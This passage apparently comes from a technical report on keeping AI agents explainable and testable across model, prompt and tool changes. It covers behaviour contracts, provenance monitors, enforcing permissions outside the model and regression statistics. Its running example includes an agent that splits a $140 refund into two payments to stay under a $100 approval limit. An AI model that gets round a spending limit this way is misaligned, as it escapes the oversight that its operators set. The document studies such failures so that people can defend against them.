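| Models | Needed for the May version; the January version escalated in all 40 runs |
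| Rejected alternative | A limit per order at the payment company, which can't offer one before autumn |
| Remove when | The payment company enforces a limit per order |

The last entry may be the most useful. Paixão and colleagues warn that without recorded reasons, maintainers may struggle to tell a lasting requirement from a workaround for an old model or an old failure. They could then keep instructions that no longer help, or delete one that the agent still needs. Here, a developer could not tell from the prompt alone that the rule is a lasting requirement and the line in the prompt is a workaround.

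A rationale record contains what the developers believed when they wrote it. They may have misjudged the cause of the problem or deliberately left out a reason. Even an honest and correct record doesn't show that the change worked.

### Tracing one escalation

On 20 June a customer who has already received $60 back for boots asks for $55 back on a scarf from the same order. The agent escalates the request, and the employee who receives it complains that $55 is well under the limit. In March the agent paid a very similar refund without escalating it.

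The run log records that the system was on release 8, that the order lookup returned the earlier $60 refund, and that the model then issued an escalation request with a note that refunds on the order would total $115. No payment was attempted, so the refund tool's own limit had no effect.

The two manifests differ in the model, the prompt and the lookup tool, so any of these could be the cause. According to record 16, the provider was retiring the January model. According to record 18, the lookup tool now returns earlier refunds because the agent needs them to follow the new line in the prompt. Record 17 contains the rule that the agent appears to have followed. The shop therefore intended the escalation, and the employee's complaint is really about the rule.

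The cause is still only a well-supported guess, because the May model might be more cautious about repeat refunds even without the new line. To find out, a developer would have to delete the line in a test copy and run the scarf request several times. The records narrowed the search to one line of the prompt, which is much quicker than starting from the whole agent.

### Tracing a past action and stopping a current one

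The provenance of an agent's action is the history of how it came about, including which components contributed and who was responsible for them. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that developers have to design this record into an agent, because ordinary logs leave out the causal links. They define the contribution of a party p, such as the payment company or the model provider, to a harmful outcome as

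κ(p) = Pr(harm | the run) − Pr(harm | the run without p's decisions)

If the harm is the two $70 refunds for one coat, the shop's prompt writer's contribution is the probability of that harm in the system as it ran, minus its probability with a neutral prompt. Nobody can read the second probability from a log. Hu and colleagues call κ a theoretical anchor and suggest approximating it by replaying runs or removing components.

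A complete log is enough to trace the two refunds next week, but stopping the second one requires a record that is available during the run, a way to recognise the pattern in time, and a control loop that can hold a payment until a person has looked at it. Hu and colleagues say that provenance without the ability to intervene is only a forensic instrument.

They trained monitors on records of earlier runs to predict from an unfinished run whether it would fail. On four benchmarks, the monitors did this much better than random scoring. On web tasks, a monitor gave a failure risk of 0.86 to runs in which the agent clicked something and then returned to the homepage, typically about a quarter of the way through. It gave 0.52 to runs in which the agent clicked repeatedly without typing, and 0.09 to runs in which, late in the run, the agent went back several pages.

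These results support early warning better than they support assigning responsibility. If the 0.52 figure is accurate, stopping every run with that pattern would interrupt almost as many successful runs as failing ones. Hu and colleagues trace one warning, about a badly aimed search, to a skill's developer, who had not specified what the skill should retrieve. The monitor only estimated that the run would fail, and Hu and colleagues interpreted the rest themselves.

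### When an updated agent can't reproduce its decisions

Suppose the provider switches off the January model at the end of June. The shop still has its logs from March, but it can no longer delete an instruction from the March agent and rerun it to see what happens. It can repeat the request with the May model, but that would test a different agent.

Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, calls this kind of shortfall the "verifiability gap". Han has lenders in mind, who may have to justify a refused loan to an examiner months later. For a given decision, the gap is

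G = max(0, R − V)

where R is the amount of verification that the decision calls for, and V is the amount that the surviving evidence allows. R rises with the agent's authority, so an agent that refuses loans needs better evidence than one that summarises applications for a human. V depends on whether an auditor can explain the decision faithfully and whether they can reproduce it. The gap can open without anyone deleting a record, because V falls when the old system disappears.

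Han's clearest demonstration uses a simple statistical credit model instead of an agent. Han trained one version on 5,808 real credit records and a second on 7,745, with the same code and thresholds, and compared them on 1,937 other applications. Overall accuracy was almost identical, but 23 decisions changed, all for applicants close to a threshold. One applicant's risk score fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, crossing the 0.55 threshold and changing the decision from a denial to a referral to a human. Each version gave the same answer every time Han ran it, so randomness did not cause the changes. An auditor with only the new version could not reproduce or explain the denial, even though that version's answers are consistent.

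To test hosted language models, Han put 32 invented financial cases, three times each, to four Claude Opus releases spanning 185 days. The second release gave the same usual answer as the first in every case, while the third differed in three cases, always towards more caution. The fourth differed in other cases, so an auditor couldn't just set aside a few known problem cases. Auditors might also want to set the temperature, which governs randomness, to zero, but requests to Claude Opus 5 that do so now return an error. The study shows that updates can break reproduction, but it has too few cases and repetitions to give much idea of how often they do.

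Being able to repeat a decision isn't enough either. In another of Han's tests, a small model run at temperature zero exactly reproduced its decisions and complete record for all 32 real credit applications. It had approved all of them, including 12 that the older credit model had denied.

Han recommends keeping an "evidence bundle" that contains the runnable model, the exact tool responses, the random settings, any messages between agents and the thresholds in force. A company can do this with a model it runs itself. If it rents the model and the provider won't release it, the other options Han gives are to reduce the agent's authority or move to a local model. The shop would probably accept a bundle without the model for refunds under $100, but a bank refusing mortgages would find that much harder to defend.

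### What developers write down and disclose

Evidence from public code suggests that many teams don't record why they change prompts. For *Prompting in the Wild* (2024), Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues collected 1,262 prompt changes from 243 established open-source projects. Of the 931 accompanying commit messages, 204 (21.9%) mentioned the prompt. Most of those said something like "Update prompts", and only 62 gave any specifics. About 13% of the edits only altered formatting or corrected spelling or grammar, so they needed no explanation. The study also covered only commit messages, so it would have missed reasons that developers gave elsewhere.

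Some of the changes made the prompts contradict themselves. One prompt included an instruction to write chapters of "a meaningful length and not short", and a later change added "Keep it short!". Checking the effects of a change was also hard because only 7 of 101 projects with documented prompt changes had test cases or example inputs that the researchers could run.

Paixão and colleagues searched more widely for reasons, reading commit messages, code review discussions, and linked problem reports for the four open-source agents in their study. They sorted these into 496 units, most of them a single reviewed change. In 236 units (48%), someone had explained why the instructions themselves changed. For example, a later maintainer can learn from "Fix issue where Gemini CLI can make changes when simply asked a question" what the new wording has to prevent. In another 208 units, developers explained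 only the accompanying code change, and in the remaining 52 they gave no reason.

The difference between 21.9% and 48% isn't evidence of progress since 2024, because the two studies counted different things in different kinds of project. In the newer study, developers gave no reason for 7% of the changes that went through a pull request, the usual route for review, and for 38% of those that didn't. Having to present a change to colleagues may prompt people to explain it, although the changes that skip review may also be more trivial.

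Paixão and colleagues found 24 units that changed the rules on permissions and risky operations and gave a reason. Only two cited safety. Thirteen cited the model's behaviour, which could include safety problems described in other terms. A maintainer who later searched the history for safety rules would miss any such problems.

Developers who use programming agents also write instruction files for their own projects. *Agent READMEs* (2025) examined 100 changes to such files and found that 92 altered the substance of the instructions. The median deletion was under 15 words, so the files mostly grow. This may be partly because the reasons for instructions are missing, which makes it risky to delete them.

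People outside the company usually see far less. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) gathered public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Ten gave users detailed traces of the agent's actions with its visible reasoning, and six showed only summaries of the reasoning. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or just a notice when the user reached a limit. Only seven had a public scaffold or framework, where an outsider might be able to follow changes to the prompts and tools. The Index found no public information for 135 of its 240 entries on safety. Companies may keep good internal records that the Index could not count, but those don't help a customer work out why an agent has changed.

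### Whether anyone can read the records

A team could keep all three records and still not understand its agent. The logs may be too long to read, and even a complete log isn't an explanation.

Government has had a similar problem for decades. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how American law made expert agencies keep records and give reasons so that courts and the public could check their decisions. The requirements piled up until they made government harder to understand. Changing one number in an air-quality standard took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble. Caputo still wants agencies that use AI to keep a dossier on each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, but argues that AI could make large records much easier to search and question.

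The results of an AI search still need checking, because a language model can misread a log, but much of the work doesn't need an AI search. In the scarf example, the developer read one run, compared two manifests and looked at three short records. Real changes to instructions also seem to be concentrated in few enough releases for developers to review them by hand. In Paixão and colleagues' data, only 29% of the steps from one release to the next changed an instruction or a tool, and for each agent, five to ten steps accounted for half of all the edited text.

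Run logs are the largest part of the record. Song proposes using software to sort every run by comparing it with the contract and a library of expected situations, so that people mainly read the failures and unfamiliar cases. This seems sensible, but Song illustrates the method with worked examples and has not tested it in a controlled experiment. Sorting also has limits. For example, the outside audit of Claude Code's logs detected a change in behaviour but could not identify its cause.

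The cost of keeping records is also a concern because it falls hardest on small companies. Hu and colleagues reply that lack of trust holds agents back more than the cost of provenance does. They cite business surveys and research on self-driving cars, but no measurement of their own scheme's cost.

A log isn't an explanation, and collecting more data doesn't make it one. Han expresses the explanatory value of a set of records as the share of the important steps it covers, multiplied by how faithfully it reflects the real process. If the agent's written reasons have nothing to do with its decisions, the second factor is zero, so storing more of them doesn't add explanatory value.

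Records can let someone test an explanation. When Han altered the applicant's details one at a time in the preserved credit model, the denial became a referral in all three tests, as expected from the stated reasons. Han could not have learned this by reading about the old decision, because the test needed a model that still ran. A company that rents its model can run such tests only until a date the provider chooses. The refund shop should therefore delete the instruction in a test copy and record what happens while the January model is still available.

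## Specifying behaviour separately from the prompt and the model

The refund shop could explain its June prompt change because a separate document contained the rule the prompt was meant to carry out. Many teams have only the prompt, so they keep editing the same text that defines what the agent should do. Once someone rewrites the refund paragraph, the old standard is gone, and nobody can tell whether the agent is breaking the rules or following new ones. Song argues that such a team has no standard against which to check for regressions. The team discovers each outside change through a fault in live use, and someone patches the prompt from memory of how the agent was built.

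A prompt is also incomplete, and what it can safely omit depends on the model. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as giving travel advice, and tested prompts that stated only some of them. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an omitted requirement more than 98% of the time. But when a newer version of GPT-4o or Llama 3 replaced an older one, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the omitted requirements, almost twice the share for stated requirements. One GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to write text that readers could skim. A team that had never written down that requirement would have had no test to detect the change.

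Putting every requirement in the prompt doesn't work well. The models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time, but with 19 requirements in the prompt, GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0% and Llama 3.3's to 79.7%. Current models probably handle long lists better. But if the best prompt for a model leaves out what that model does anyway, the prompt can't also be the full list of requirements. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping a stable list of requirements, checking all of it whenever the model changes, and choosing again which items to put in the prompt.

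Another problem with long prompts is that a fix for one case can break a distant one. The model reads the whole prompt at every step, so an instruction can affect cases it wasn't written for. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) describes 54 cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 failed a programming task but solved it after the experimenters removed a single constraint. In nine of them, a stated bound had led the model to write an optimised solution with a bug, and without the bound it wrote a simpler program that worked. The experimenters picked cases where the removal helped, so these cases don't indicate how often this happens. It also happens in products, as when Anthropic's limit on reply length lowered scores on one evaluation.

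### From Meyer's contracts to the behaviour contract

In the 1980s Bertrand Meyer proposed design by contract, which treats each call from one part of a program to another as an agreement. The caller must meet the preconditions, the called routine must meet the postconditions, and invariants must hold throughout. The contract for a square-root routine, for instance, can require a number that isn't negative and guarantee a result whose square is that number, within rounding error. Programmers can then change how the routine calculates the root without consulting anyone who uses it.

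Meyer's method assumes that the same input always gives the same output, which isn't true of an agent. Song therefore turns preconditions into required evidence and authority, postconditions into a set of acceptable outcomes, and invariants into prohibitions that software outside the model enforces. The resulting behaviour contract has five parts, b = (C, I, A, V, G), and covers one consequential decision with one accountable owner. The refund agent's might contain:

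| Part | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| C: context and preconditions | The customer has logged in and owns the order; the order total and earlier refunds are available |
| I: inputs | Requests for money back on a delivered order, but not disputes raised through a bank |
| A: acceptable outcomes | A refund within the limit, a handover to an employee, a question to the customer, or a refusal that cites the policy |
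| V: verdict | Code adds up the payments; a grading model checks the explanation given to the customer |
| G: operating limits | At most 12 tool calls and two minutes; no access to other customers' data |

Any outcome in A is acceptable, and the agent can reach it by any sensible route. A test that required one exact sequence of tool calls would fail a new model just for checking the delivery date before the price.

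Code checks whatever it can and a grading model checks the rest. A run must pass both. A grader that can't reach a conclusion returns "indeterminate". Song counts this result as a failure for rules about safety or missing evidence and leaves it out of the calculation for rules about quality.

Every rule has an identifier, such as R01, that is never reused. A retired rule keeps its identifier and its replacement gets a new one, so an old log that cites R01 can't be mistaken for evidence about a later rule.

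Tests, permission settings and logs cite the contract rules they serve, but the contract doesn't mention any part of the implementation. If it named the refund tool, renaming the tool would require a new version of the contract, and the contract's owner would have to approve a change that didn't affect customers. With one-way references, the version number goes up only when someone has decided that the agent should behave differently. Because tests cite rules, a simple program can also check that every rule has at least one test.

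### Missing evidence is not a negative finding

Under Song's method, when required evidence is missing, outdated or unreadable, the agent may only hold off or pass the case to a person, and it must name what is missing. It can't substitute zero or "no". For example, if a search for earlier refunds returns an error, the agent can't assume there were none. Even if the search works and finds nothing, the agent can conclude there were none only if the contract's owner has decided that the source is complete enough.

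Song ran a small example to show the difference. A program had to find 600 kilowatts of power across two data centres. The second had 400 available, and there was no record for the first. A version using a common programming shortcut read the missing record as zero and reported a shortage of 200 kilowatts. The version written to the contract reported insufficient evidence and named the site. When the first site did have zero capacity, both versions correctly reported the shortage. The shortcut version's output was the same in both situations, so a language model summarising it for a manager could not have told them apart.

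This example did not include a language model, so it demonstrates the rule but not whether agents follow it. If the refund agent treats a failed lookup as "no earlier refunds", it could pay the same customer twice.

### Three rules, a new model and a new tool

Version 1.2 of the shop's contract contained rule R01, under which any refund above $100 needs an employee's approval. Version 1.3 has these three rules:

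- **R02:** The agent must not tell a customer that a payment has been made unless the payment system has confirmed it.
- **R03:** If the agent can't establish the order total and everything already paid back on the order, it must not pay. It must hand the case to an employee and name what is missing.
- **R04:** Without an employee's approval, the agent must not give a customer more than $100 in total for one order, in money or credit.

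R01 had seemed clear until the May model sometimes split a $140 refund into two payments in tests. It was unclear whether R01 allowed this, since neither payment was above $100. Song would class this as a defect in the contract and send it to the contract's owner instead of the person who edits the prompt. The owner retired R01 and wrote R04, which applies the limit to the whole order.

Tests of the January model had not revealed the gap in the rule because the model escalated in all 40 runs. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) found a similar effect in coding models. Leaving details out of a task made the models' answers 2.79 times as inconsistent on average, but for a large fraction of the tasks the models still settled on one reading and gave no sign that anything was missing. Forty matching runs are therefore poor evidence that a rule is complete.

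When the provider later replaces the May model, the wording of R02, R03 and R04 stays the same. The developers rerun the tests attached to each rule, and the new model may need different wording in the prompt or none at all. R04 has the least protection of the three, because the payment company limits only single refunds, and the limit on total refunds for an order depends on the model following its instructions.

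Next, the shop adds a tool that issues store credit. R04 already covers it, because the rule limits what the customer receives. If the owner had written that the refund tool must not pay more than $100 per order, the agent could have refunded $90 and added $50 of credit without breaking the rule.

Because of R03, the developers need to extend the order lookup before launch. It returns earlier refunds but not earlier credit, so with the new credit tool switched on, the agent could no longer establish what a customer had already received and would have to hand over every request. The developers also need to make the credit tool return a confirmation, because otherwise the agent would break R02 by telling a customer about the credit. The contract stays at version 1.3 throughout, but its tests need new cases.

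### Keeping a change from spreading

One way to limit how much of the system a change can affect is to give each tool a narrow interface. A refund tool that accepts only an order number and an amount lets the model only issue refunds, whereas a tool that forwards any request to the payment company lets it use everything the company offers, including functions added later.

Even a narrow interface can change, as the registry of tool servers showed. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) stores a fingerprint of the interface description that the developers approved and applies ten checks to each proposed call. In 45 synthetic cases, it detected all 35 faults, blocking 29 and flagging the other six for review or with a warning. It blocked none of the 10 safe calls. Gupta hasn't yet tested it on real traffic, or on tools whose behaviour changes while their interface stays the same.

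Another choice is to enforce permissions outside the model. Microsoft points out that an instruction in a prompt reaches the model in the same stream of text as the customer's messages, retrieved documents and anything an attacker has inserted. The company's Agent Control Specification, released in June 2026, puts the rules in a separate file, and ordinary software checks them at eight points in a run, such as before a tool call. At each point the policy can allow, deny or escalate the action, or issue a warning. If the check itself breaks down, the software is meant to refuse the action. In Microsoft's example, an email agent tries to write to someone outside the company and the policy denies the call. The same file produces the same decision in Python and JavaScript programs.

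The shop could enforce R04 this way without waiting for the payment company to offer a limit per order. Before running a refund or issuing credit, its control loop would add up everything already given on the order and refuse any amount that took the total above $100. The policy can consider only what the surrounding program passes to it, so the loop would have to supply those earlier payments. A new model would then be unable to overpay, although the developers would still have to test how it reacts to a refusal.

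Microsoft has also released ASSERT, a tool that generates tests from written policies. With both tools, a team could use one policy document to test an agent and to restrict it. Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework* (2026), which announces both tools, includes endorsements from partner companies but no trial results.

When several agents share the work, a single contract for all of them would need rechecking after every change. Song writes one for the whole system, one for each agent and one for each handover, plus a separate kind for agents that modify themselves. Suppose the shop has one agent judge photographs of damaged goods and another make the payment. Three rules apply whenever one hands work to the other:

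- The receiving agent gets no authority that the sender or the original customer lacked, and the control software works this out without relying on the sender's word.
- Facts and guesses travel separately. "The sleeve is torn" is a fact from the photograph, while "the courier probably tore it" remains a guess until someone checks.
- Every change to money or data has one named owner.

*Agent Contracts* (2026) applies a similar principle to resources, so that an agent delegating work can't hand out more time or money than it has. With these boundaries in place, the shop can replace the photograph model and first recheck the agent that uses it and that agent's handover. If both still meet their contracts, the paying agent needs much less checking.

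The evidence for Song's method as a whole still comes from constructed examples, and Song names a controlled trial as the most important next step. Besides the power-allocation program, the examples include an agent that moderates product reviews, with figures Song made up to illustrate the method.

### Bhardwaj's formal version

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) separates hard rules, which an agent must never break, from soft rules, which it may break briefly if it recovers. An agent satisfies a contract at level (p, δ, k) if it meets two conditions, each with probability at least p. It must keep every hard rule for the whole session, and whenever the share of soft rules it is keeping falls below 1 − δ, that share must recover within k steps.

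Recovery makes a large difference in long sessions. An agent that complies with probability q at each of T steps gets through all of them with probability q^T, which for q = 0.99 and T = 100 is about 37%. If a correction succeeds with probability r after each violation, the chance that every violation is repaired is at least

1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r)

With r = 0.95 this comes to 95%. The calculation treats the steps as independent, which is doubtful for an agent whose early mistakes stay in its context.

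The drift bound treats drift D, a score for how far the agent's behaviour has moved from a reference, as the result of a steady push away and a pull back:

dD = (α − γD)dt + σdW

Here α is the natural rate of drift, γ is the strength of the contract's corrections, and σdW is random noise. Over time the average drift settles at α/γ, so doubling the strength of correction halves it. The theorem holds for any process that obeys this equation, but experiments have to establish whether real agents do.

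Bhardwaj tested seven models as financial advisers, running each through 30 six-turn sessions under a contract and 30 without one. The agents under a contract had the rules in their prompt, and the software prompted the model to try again after a soft violation.

| Average over seven models | With contract | Without contract |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hard rules kept | 97.3% | 96.1% |
| Soft violations per session | 6.15 | 0.10 |
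| Drift score | 0.099 | Not measured |

Bhardwaj interprets the second row as a "transparency effect", in which contracts reveal violations that would otherwise go unseen, but the paper's method makes this hard to accept. The figure of 0.10 comes from running the same evaluator over recordings of the uncontracted sessions. If those sessions had contained about six hidden violations each, the evaluator should have found them. Either the contracted agents broke more soft rules, or the experiment measured the two groups differently.

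The improvement on hard rules was statistically significant for only two of the seven models, Mistral Large 3 and Claude Opus 4.6. In longer, 12-turn sessions, drift never exceeded 0.264, but GPT-5.2's drift score doubled from about 0.083 in the first eight turns to 0.169 by the twelfth. There is no drift score for agents without a contract, so we can't tell whether the contract limited drift.

The software found every violation in the accompanying benchmark's 200 scenarios. These scenarios are prewritten traces with the relevant facts already labelled. As Bhardwaj acknowledges, the result therefore shows that the software applies its own rules consistently, but doesn't test whether it can spot violations in a live agent.

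Copying a contract into the prompt can also trigger content filters. Bhardwaj found that words such as "prohibited" and "session termination" set off the cloud platform's default filter, which blocked 40–60% of legitimate sessions. Bhardwaj had to soften the wording and use a less restrictive filter.

Song considers the two approaches complementary, because Bhardwaj's software could enforce a contract that a team writes and maintains by Song's method. That seems right, but Bhardwaj's results are weak evidence that contracts make agents behave better. Neither Song nor Bhardwaj measures whether developers understand their agents better.

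### Goals that nobody can write down in full

One objection is that no list of rules captures what people want from an agent. Song accepts that an agent can pass every test and still fail in a way the contract doesn't cover, and Bhardwaj warns that a few shallow rules can produce high scores and a false sense of security. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, models met 41.1% of omitted requirements overall, but only 22.9% of those that applied under special conditions, such as warning travellers about the weather. Written rules therefore help most in unusual cases, which are probably also the cases people forget most often when writing the rules.

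The objection is much stronger against a contract for everything an agent does than against a contract for one decision. A shop can state exactly how much money an agent may pay out without approval, even if it can't define good service. Song recommends starting with one contract and about 8 to 20 test situations, then adding rules as real use exposes gaps, which is how the refund shop came to add R04. Song also doubts that open-ended uses such as companionship would benefit much. For those, a contract could still ban particular actions, but it would be little help in judging whether the agent was doing its job well.

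### Whether sound parts make a sound system

The other objection is that guarantees for separate agents don't add up to a guarantee for the system. Bhardwaj proves that they can, under conditions. Each agent must deliver what the next one needs, their permissions must not conflict, and one agent's recovery must not spoil the next one's starting point. Even then, reliability falls along the chain. With five agents that each meet their contract 95% of the time and four handovers that each work 98% of the time, the guarantee for the whole is

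0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.71

Multiplying like this assumes that the agents fail independently. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested that assumption on 6,000 tasks, using two copies of a small Mistral model, one handing work to the other. The first copy failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%. If those failures had been independent, both copies would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%.

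The effect of overlapping failures depends on what the second agent is for. If a job needs both agents to succeed, the overlap helps. Both succeeded on 60% of tasks, compared with the 38% expected if they failed independently. If the second agent is there to catch the first one's mistakes, the overlap is a serious problem. When the first copy failed, the second also failed in 92% of cases, so a shop that had a second copy of the same model review its refunds might catch very few errors. This is an inference, because the second agent in this experiment was not a reviewer.

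Some of the overlap must come from agents passing along bad work, but Bhardwaj and colleagues also found it between agents that never saw each other's output. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but choosing one from a different company did not consistently reduce it further.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) goes further and argues that for some groups of people and agents, contracts on individual members are structurally insufficient. A small version of this problem could easily occur at the shop. A customer asks for $80 back by both chat and email, and two agents handle the requests at the same time. Each looks up the order, finds no earlier refund and pays. Both agents had the evidence they needed and stayed under $100, but the customer has received $160 for one order. R04 therefore belongs in the contract for the whole system, which Song would write first.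 To uphold it, the shop needs to route all payments through a single check that records each one before allowing the next.

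## Testing again after a change

A behaviour contract gives the refund shop rules to test against, but a test result applies only to the version of the agent that produced it. After a change, the developers need re-verification, which means gathering new evidence that their earlier claims still hold. They can rarely repeat every test, and because the agent behaves differently from run to run, they also have to distinguish real changes in its behaviour from random variation.

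### From a change to a decision

Suppose the provider announces in September that it will retire the May model and offers a replacement. The developers start by identifying which of their claims the change affects, a step known as change-impact analysis. The release manifest shows which part is new, and the dependencies listed with each explanation show which claims relied on the old part. Nearly all their claims about the agent's choices did, including that it counts earlier refunds and escalates when a lookup fails. Any probes that read the May model's activations also need retesting. The payment company's $100 limit doesn't depend on the model, so the developers don't need to retest it.

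In ordinary software, a tool can record which lines of code each test runs and, after an edit, select the tests that run the edited lines. With an agent, the same method would select every test after every prompt edit, because the model reads the whole prompt at each step. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Component Testing* that evidence needs explicit expiry conditions. Someone decides in advance which changes invalidate a claim, which warning signs should prompt retesting, and how much to retest. For the claim that the agent escalates when a lookup fails, the invalidating changes might include a new model, a prompt edit and a change to the lookup tool's error messages.

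Next, the developers choose which tests to run. Song starts with tests of the ordinary code around the model, using canned model responses, because they cost almost nothing. The next stage runs 5–15% of the full test set, including every safety test, every test of the contract being changed, a test for every fault the team has fixed, and a sample of routine cases. Song warns against using a cheaper model to save money at this stage, since how well one model follows instructions doesn't predict how well another will. The full set runs later, followed by a comparison on protected cases that nobody may use to tune the prompt. If a developer opens a protected case to debug a failure, it moves to the ordinary set and a new case replaces it. When the whole model changes, the shop would want to go through every stage.

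The developers then run the old and new models on the same cases, keeping everything else constant. They have to do this before the provider switches off the old model, because scores from earlier tests are a poor substitute for a new run. For example, release 7 passed 118 of 120 tests and release 8 passed 121 of 124, but those totals don't show which release was better because release 8 was tested on four more cases.

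Stand-ins replace the real tools so that no money moves. Song's stand-ins return the recorded answer that matches the arguments of each call. A simpler stand-in that replayed answers in their original order would return the wrong one if the new model checked the delivery date before the price. Both kinds are of limited use once the agent makes a call that has no recorded answer.

If the new model does well, the shop can try it on a small share of real customers before releasing it to everyone. If it breaks a rule, the developers can fix the prompt, but the new prompt needs its own tests. They can also roll back to the previous manifest while the May model is still available. After that, the shop might have to send every refund to an employee until a fix passes the tests. Rolling back also doesn't recover money the agent has paid out or remove notes it has saved to memory.

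### Five assumptions that agents break

Mirto and colleagues identify five assumptions of simple component testing that agents break. They call these the determinacy, decomposition, specification, environment and temporal mismatches. All five apply to the refund agent:

| Ordinary testing assumes that... | In the refund agent... |
|---|---|
| repeating a test gives the same result | the May model split a $140 refund in only 9 of 40 runs |
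| good parts, with tests of how they connect, make a good whole | two agents can each follow the rules and still refund one customer twice |
| people can state requirements exactly | nobody can define every case in which the agent should ask a question first |
| a test environment can stand in for the real one | customers change their minds, and other companies change their tools |
| a result from before release stays valid | a new model or a saved note can change what the agent does |

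Several of these difficulties are older than agents, as Mirto and colleagues acknowledge. Engineers have long dealt with varying results in software that runs many processes at once, and with changing surroundings in control systems. Agents are harder to test because nobody can list all the acceptable runs in advance, the ordinary-language descriptions of their tools can change unnoticed, and memory makes their behaviour depend on earlier events. Ordinary tests are still the right choice for predictable parts, such as the code that enforces the refund limit.

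Few papers on testing and overseeing agentic systems focus on whether evidence stays valid over time. Mirto and colleagues screened 4,767 records, selected 262 papers, and classified each by its main topic. Only 14 (5.3%) were mainly about this question, while the largest group, 105 papers, was about how well agents behave on tasks. In 209 of the papers, the system under study didn't adapt at all.

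These figures measure the quantity of published research, not its quality. A single reviewer screened the papers, and a paper mainly about safety might also contain something useful on updates. The search covered only papers public by the end of March 2026, so it missed some newer work on retesting. Still, 14 papers is very few, given that American and European regulators already expect makers of AI-based medical devices to manage changes after release.

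### How many runs are enough

An agent that succeeds 95% of the time has about a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. An agent's pass^k score is the share of cases in which all k runs succeed. Song uses three to five runs per case and requires a score of 100% on safety rules, because one forbidden action in five runs would still be a breach in live use.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k scores. An agent with a 95% chance of success on every case has an expected pass^8 score of 66%, while one that always succeeds on 95% of cases and always fails on the others scores 95%. Consistent failures are also much easier to repair because developers can reproduce them reliably.

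Small declines take a surprising number of runs to detect. Suppose the success rate may have fallen from p₁ = 90% to p₂ = 87%. For an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent runs needed for each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 1,770

Detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80% takes only about 200 runs per version. A shop that ran 200 cases every week to look for silent changes, and compared them with an earlier 200, would have a good chance of noticing a fall that large but would usually miss a much smaller one. Repeating the same cases doesn't solve this, because running 100 cases 18 times each gives 1,800 runs but reveals little about requests that differ from those 100.

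Comparing the versions case by case can make a smaller test set go further. Suppose that out of 200 cases, the old version passes 180 and the new one 174, which is again a fall from 90% to 87%. Let b be the number of cases that only the old version passes, and c the number that only the new version passes. Song recommends McNemar's test, which uses only these disagreements:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

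If the new version fails six cases that the old one passed and fixes none, chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.03). If it fails 16 such cases and fixes 10 others, the total number of passes still falls by six, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time (p = 0.33). Both p-values come from the exact form of the test, which is better when the two versions disagree on few cases.

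An agent that passes every test run may still fail sometimes. If it breaks a rule with probability p, its chance of passing n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n. The January model escalated a $140 refund in all 40 test runs, but its true failure rate on that request could still have been about 7%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. By then it is probably less work to have the control loop refuse overpayments than to keep testing whether the model will attempt them.

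### When the average rises and a rule fails

Song illustrates the danger of averages with an invented agent that approves product reviews. Its developers edit the prompt because the agent sends too many angry but acceptable reviews to a human. They test 200 cases before and after the edit, and a case passes only if all five runs succeed:

| Cases | Passed before | Passed after |
|---|---|---|
| 120 ordinary reviews | 114 | 119 |
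| 40 ambiguous reviews or outdated policies | 38 | 38 |
| 20 reviews the agent should decide itself | 10 | 17 |
| 20 reviews containing personal data | 20 | 17 |
| All 200 | 182 (91.0%) | 191 (95.5%) |

Song puts the final total at 93.5%, but the rows add up to 95.5%. The average has improved on either figure, so a team that looked only at the total would release the agent, even though it has started to approve reviews that contain people's email addresses.

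A negative flip is a case that the old version passed and the new one fails. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) takes the term from Echterhoff and colleagues, who found that model updates can cause such failures even when overall performance improves. For example, *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o was up to 50% worse than its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, at handling missing imports when writing code.

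Some negative flips, cases that pass in one run and fail in the next, happen by chance. If an agent has a 90% chance of passing each of 200 cases, running the same version twice will produce about 18 negative flips (200 × 0.9 × 0.1) and about 18 in the other direction. Real agents usually have fewer, because they pass some cases every time. Developers can run the old version twice to measure how many negative flips happen by chance, and treat only a higher number as a sign that the change did harm.

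Chishti and colleagues propose compatibility gates to stop a good average from hiding a serious failure. Developers sort tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, set a threshold for each category, and hold back any update that misses a threshold. For a programming assistant, they suggest that more than 95% of database code should pass its tests, all structured output should be correctly formatted, and no code should contain a security violation. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) gives a broader list of risks to start from: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy, bias, instability after changes, and misuse. The refund shop could have separate gates for overpayments, privacy and false statements about payments.

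In a small manual trial, Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Authentication and database code stayed fairly stable from model to model, but structured output often changed. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a safety test the next. They suspect an unannounced update, but they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so the difference could have been chance.

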